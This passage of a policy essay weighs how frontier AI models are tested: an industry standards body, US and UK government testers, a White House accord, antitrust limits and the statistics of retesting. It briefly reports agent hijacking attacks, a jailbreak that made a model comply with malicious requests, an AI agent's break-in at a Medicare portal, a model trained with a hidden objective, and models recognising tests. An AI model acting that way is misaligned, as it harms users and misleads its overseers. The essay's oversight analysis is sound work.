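Random assignment would need some adjustment for AI. Only a few organisations can do this work, and one that is good at finding cyber risks may be poor at finding biological ones. The body could draw at random from those qualified for each job and change the team every few years. Companies would probably resist. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to some bonds, but the final law left the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never adopted the idea.

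Even when fees are pooled, developers can still cut the whole fund. The accounting profession did something similar when it refused to pay for its own oversight board's inquiry into conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies commit both money and access to their models for several years in one agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Industry money would go to shared testing tools, not to whoever defines what "safe" means.

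An independent majority on the board is worth having, but the accounting board had one too, and it did not protect that board's budget. It also matters who appoints the independent members. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do, they will probably choose respected people who broadly share their outlook. A board of Turing Award winners could include several who have worked for or advised the companies.

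The board that replaced the accountants' system is better protected because the law requires companies to fund it. An AI body funded the same way could take nearly all its money from developers without depending on their goodwill. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot set this up themselves, because only Congress can make the payments compulsory.

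## Government testing of AI and the response to an industry body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can set up a standards body without permission, but only a government can require other developers to join it or accept a pass from it as meeting a legal requirement. By early December 2026, the US government had done neither. It was still testing some models itself, and it had asked six companies to hire their own auditors.

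### What government testers can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026, it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from its parent agency, NIST, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with few or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model could do if misused. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests on classified computer systems.

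The government's clearest advantage is its classified knowledge. A private tester checking whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon can ask it questions, but can't tell whether a surprising answer is a real shortcut or nonsense, because the correct answers are secret. US law automatically classifies most information about designing nuclear weapons, so an industry body can't solve this by hiring a physicist to write an answer key.

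A government can sometimes let others benefit from secret information without revealing it. In 2025, Anthropic and the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile built a filter that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In early tests, it sorted about 96% of them correctly. Similarly, intelligence agencies know which methods hostile states already use in cyberattacks, so they can judge whether a model adds anything. OpenAI's June plan for federal regulation lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among things no private company can replicate.

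Much of what government testers find does not require secret information, though. In 2025, CAISI discovered two flaws in an OpenAI agent. Attacks that combined them succeeded about half the time in taking over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Good engineers from a rival developer could probably have found the same flaws.

Government testers can also examine models from companies that would never join an American industry body. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An industry body could run that test on any model with published weights, but readers would be suspicious if a body funded by American developers criticised their Chinese competitor.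 The US government isn't neutral about China either, but it doesn't sell a competing model.

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and publishes much more of it. It belongs to a network of ten government testing bodies, from countries including Japan, Kenya and the United States. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first shared guidance on running evaluations. If an industry body followed the guidance, governments could more easily compare its results with their own.

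### What limits them

Both governments depend on developers' consent to test their models. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls a first for a major model. The institute did include Mythos 5.1 in its October study of AI attacks, but testing after a release cannot delay it. In mid-September, a parliamentary committee recommended giving the institute a basis in law.

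Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says CAISI has no permanent legal standing either. The article says all five major American labs now take part in CAISI's tests, but it doesn't count Meta among them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. A tester who wants to see the next model therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, like an auditor who wants to keep a client.

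Finding independent experts is hard too. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials were reportedly worried about his connection to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. A government that rejects people who have recently worked at a frontier developer rules out many of those who know how to test a frontier model. OpenAI suggests that AI researchers could work temporarily in government. This would resemble the staff loans that INPO relies on and would raise the same doubts about loyalty.

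Government expertise seems to be improving. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, but that by May 2026 agencies felt ready to test a model without that help (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*). However, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described CAISI in November as a "tiny" division without a permanent leader.

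CAISI had also stopped publishing its research. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* traces this to June, when officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to halt its public reports while the White House implemented a new order. Security agencies and the Commerce Department were competing for control of model testing, and companies including OpenAI argued that CAISI should keep its powers. By November, the administration had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

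Testers have good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped to build a weapon would be dangerous. But CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models contained nothing like that, and customers could use it. When a government testing unit publishes nothing, outsiders can't judge its work any better than they can judge INPO's.

### How the White House changed course

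The White House drafted its first plan for testing frontier models in May 2026. Under this voluntary plan, developers would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a powerful new model before releasing it, and the National Security Agency would have run classified evaluations. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

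President Trump postponed the order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying it could hurt American companies in their competition with China. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had told officials the night before that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory. This was a reasonable prediction, because Hassabis's plan for an industry body, published in July, would make such a review compulsory.

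Trump signed a different order in June, directing his cybersecurity officials to develop tests of whether American models could hack critical software and systems. Meanwhile, the government was restricting releases case by case. Its export controls forced Anthropic to switch off two models, and SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

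Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices brokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, describes an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. Officials then circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation covering the most advanced developers. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had run into trouble. Sacks was publicly attacking the idea that month, which probably made progress harder.

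Even a signed order would have created a weaker body than FINRA. Brokers must join FINRA because Congress requires it by law. A president could tell federal agencies to cooperate with an AI body, or to buy only models that had passed its evaluation, but could not require every developer to join.

The June order's testing framework got further, and the White House finished it in August after inviting companies to review a draft. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents anyway. Officials need to keep individual test questions secret, but they have much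 less reason to hide who must take the tests or what happens to a model that fails.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of checking. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to access systems they should not. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that this monitoring works, and a committee of the company's board will review both sets of findings.

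Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it came with no enforcement mechanism. The accord's text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

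At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies set dates, which Reuters reported from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company is supposed to have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting its controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for those controls, and held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

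The companies will only "aim" to hold the committee meeting by that date. Even if the committee meets on time, it may have very little to review, because the company's minimum standards could be a few days old. Still, a promise with dates is better than one without. A company that falsely says in public that it has met the dates might also face a claim that it deceived customers or investors.

Under the accord, each company checks itself and hires an auditor. There is no peer evaluation, so a company learns about the other five only what they choose to share. A separate White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027. The report may show whether the administration still wants an industry body.

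### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks an AI version of FINRA would be captured from the start, meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a strongly partisan article, quotes his remarks from August. Sacks said that "self-regulatory" was a "fig leaf" for a new government agency that would approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval.

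Sacks has a point about the name, because Hassabis's plan is much closer to licensing than to INPO's private advice. Developers would pay for the body, but federal agencies would oversee it, and after the voluntary stage developers could not release a frontier model without passing its tests.

The queue is also a real risk, though it depends on staffing. A body that tested one model at a time and took 30 days for each would finish about 12 a year. If developers submitted 20 a year, eight would be waiting after the first year and 16 after the second. Two teams could test all 20 each year. Sacks also compares the plan with drug and aircraft approvals, which he says take years, but Hassabis proposed a maximum of 30 days.

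In September, after Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead of everybody else that they could do so without a law, an antitrust exemption or evaluators to police the companies trailing them. He also accused them of pretending that METR, the non-profit evaluator, is independent of Anthropic when it has ties to the company's investors and staff.

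The question about METR deserves an answer. METR's researchers took no money from the developer when they investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, but evaluators can go easy on friends at a company even if it doesn't pay them. The rest of the argument is weaker. Sacks is right that the two leading companies he describes could slow down without the government's permission, but either would lose customers if it slowed down alone. Each would want to check that the other had really slowed down, and mutual evaluation could let them do that.

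### Compulsory alternatives

On 10 November, after the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, the Australian government announced that frontier developers would have to meet binding standards to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties: developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt when the standards change. A new public regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

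The government has not said which companies count as frontier developers, how large the penalties will be or what an independent evaluation must include. A parliamentary committee wanted to limit the use of voluntary disclosures as evidence against the company that made them. The November announcement did not mention this, although the government has agreed to explore a similar idea. A peer evaluation body might qualify as an independent evaluator under the Australian plan, but a regulator could reasonably question whether a company's rivals are independent when that company will soon evaluate them.

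The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can use the EU's code of practice to show that it complies. Once official European standards exist, developers that follow them will be legally presumed to comply. Private organisations write such standards at the European Commission's request, so companies can influence a text that has legal effect, but the Commission can still examine the models themselves.

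Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to put the government permanently in charge of evaluation. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes examining developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Examiners would check whether each developer follows its own published safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. A private organisation could eventually help to check compliance, but the government would always judge the frameworks.

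Under ARI's plan, private verifiers would take on work in stages. At first, the government would do every examination. Once there were enough accredited verifiers, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer for every type of risk. Later, two verifiers could do the examinations, with the government choosing one of them. A large difference between the two results would prompt a review. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controls, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one developer.

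The government would conduct some of the examinations itself at every stage. This is meant to keep it from losing its own inspectors, as happened with American hospitals. Passing would not protect a developer from lawsuits, and ARI would not penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone.

| | US accord | Australian plan | EU law | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
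| Who evaluates? | The company and an auditor it hires | Independent evaluators, not yet defined | The developer, with checks by the Commission | The government, possibly joined by private verifiers |
| Who can punish? | Nobody | A new regulator | The Commission | The government |
| What would a private pass be worth? | Nothing in law | Undecided | Following official standards creates a presumption of compliance | It would count as evidence but give no immunity |

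ARI thinks the government can keep enough expertise to lead but will eventually have too much work to do alone. ARI seems right about the workload, but its claim about expertise is less certain because CAISI is tiny and its leadership has been unstable. ARI's plan would need Congress to pay for a much larger testing agency while the White House prefers companies to police themselves.

### What official acceptance would give an industry body

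If Congress accepted an industry body's findings as part of a legal scheme, it could require every frontier developer to join the body, and Meta could no longer stay out. The body could then publish a harsh finding without the risk that the developer would leave in protest.

Members would spend less time on repeated tests. Suppose the industry body and the government each need 30 days with a new model. Testing one after the other would delay the release by 60 days. If both used the same test environments and the government repeated only part of the work, both might finish within 30 days. This would be a strong reason to cooperate for companies that tried to cut the government's access from 90 days to 14.

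Acceptance could also give the body some access to classified knowledge. An American organisation can get clearance to hold secrets only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. A sponsored body could have a few cleared employees who learn from officials which abilities matter most. But an engineer on loan from a competitor who did this work would learn exactly how another company's model might be dangerous, so the body would probably limit the work to its permanent staff.

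A body with this much power would need a public agency that could overrule its decisions, as FINRA's legal troubles show. CAISI has no such authority, so Congress would have to give it that authority or choose another agency.

### Antitrust law and the request for a waiver

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They usually judge joint safety standards more leniently, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

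A safety body can still break the law if one member uses it against a rival. In the 1970s, an executive at a maker of boiler safety devices sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped prepare a committee letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI body that borrowed testers from one developer to judge another would run a similar risk, which is another reason for the body's own staff to decide what the results mean.

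An agreement among developers to slow down carries more legal risk. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to hold back their best models would be making much the same argument.

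Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers coordinate on safety standards. The Federal Trade Commission is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious". According to Fladgate, he warned that companies seeking exemptions while lobbying for new rules could look as if they were "moat digging", or making it harder for others to enter their market.

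Ferguson's suspicion is well founded for a joint slowdown, which would protect the leading companies from one another and could raise prices. It is much less justified for shared tests and warnings, which probably need no waiver. In 2014, the two enforcement agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2004 law limits the damages that a standards organisation must pay if it notifies the agencies of its work, though it does not protect the organisation's members. An AI body could ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan before starting.

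Official supervision could give an industry body more protection from antitrust law. In 2007, the Supreme Court held that securities law displaced antitrust law in a dispute over how banks sold new shares, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission actively regulated the conduct. An AI body might get similar treatment if an agency had the legal power to review its rules and used that power, but a White House endorsement alone would not be enough.

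### What would remain without official acceptance

An industry body could still be useful if the government ignored it. It could circulate warnings, certify auditors and review how members manage safety. Insurers and large customers could ask to see the results. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does roughly this for US nuclear plants. But every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor when private pressure fails.

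An unrecognised AI body would have neither advantage. Meta could stay out, and a member could leave after a bad report. Passing an evaluation would not protect a developer from a sudden intervention like the one Anthropic faced in June. Members might wonder what they were paying for, especially if they also had to hire an auditor and give CAISI access to the same model.

Officials could read the industry body's findings and act on serious ones without treating a pass as proof of safety. This would take few resources and would not commit them to anything, but they would need to say in advance which findings they would act on. Otherwise, the body's members might avoid recording anything that could lead to a blocked release.

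### How little a few clean retests prove

If the government gave legal force to a pass from the industry body, it would need to know how often the body missed a problem. Officials could check by retesting a sample, as in Medicare's validation surveys of hospitals. But Medicare has thousands of hospitals to sample from, while there might be only three frontier AI models, too few for a reliable estimate.

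Suppose the government retests three models that the industry body has passed and finds no serious fault in any of them. Let *m* be the miss rate, meaning the share of passed models that have a serious fault the body missed. If each retest is an independent draw and government testers find every fault, the chance that *n* retests all come back clean is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

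(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For three retests, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. The clean results are therefore compatible with a body that misses a serious fault in more than half of the models it passes.

| Clean retests | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

GAO sampled 500 hospitals and found that the Joint Commission had missed serious deficiencies at about 25% of them. If an AI industry body missed problems at the same rate, there would be a 42% chance that three retests would reveal none of its misses, but 500 retests would almost certainly reveal some.

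Frontier developers release too few models to reach 500 retests soon. If five companies each released four models a year and the government retested them all, 500 retests would take 25 years. Forty would take two years, and the models at the end of that period might have little in common with those at the start. The true uncertainty is also larger than the table shows, because two models from one developer often share training methods and therefore faults, so their results aren't independent. If a model can recognise a test, its results may mislead both government and industry testers.

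Officials could learn more from each model by comparing the two sets of results task by task, instead of asking only whether both testers passed it. They could also test the industry body by giving it models with planted faults. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. A government could commission 20 such models, mix them with normal ones and count how many the industry body caught. This would measure the body's skill directly, whereas a retest that finds nothing may mean only that the model had no fault to find. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, so a good score could still overstate the body's skill somewhat.

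An AI regulator could avoid Medicare's dependence on a private inspector by continuing to test every frontier model itself, at least for the most dangerous abilities. There are few enough models to make this affordable. The regulator could then give weight to an industry body's reviews of how developers are managed. Rivals' experience is most useful in those reviews, and a mistake in them is less likely to put a dangerous model on sale.
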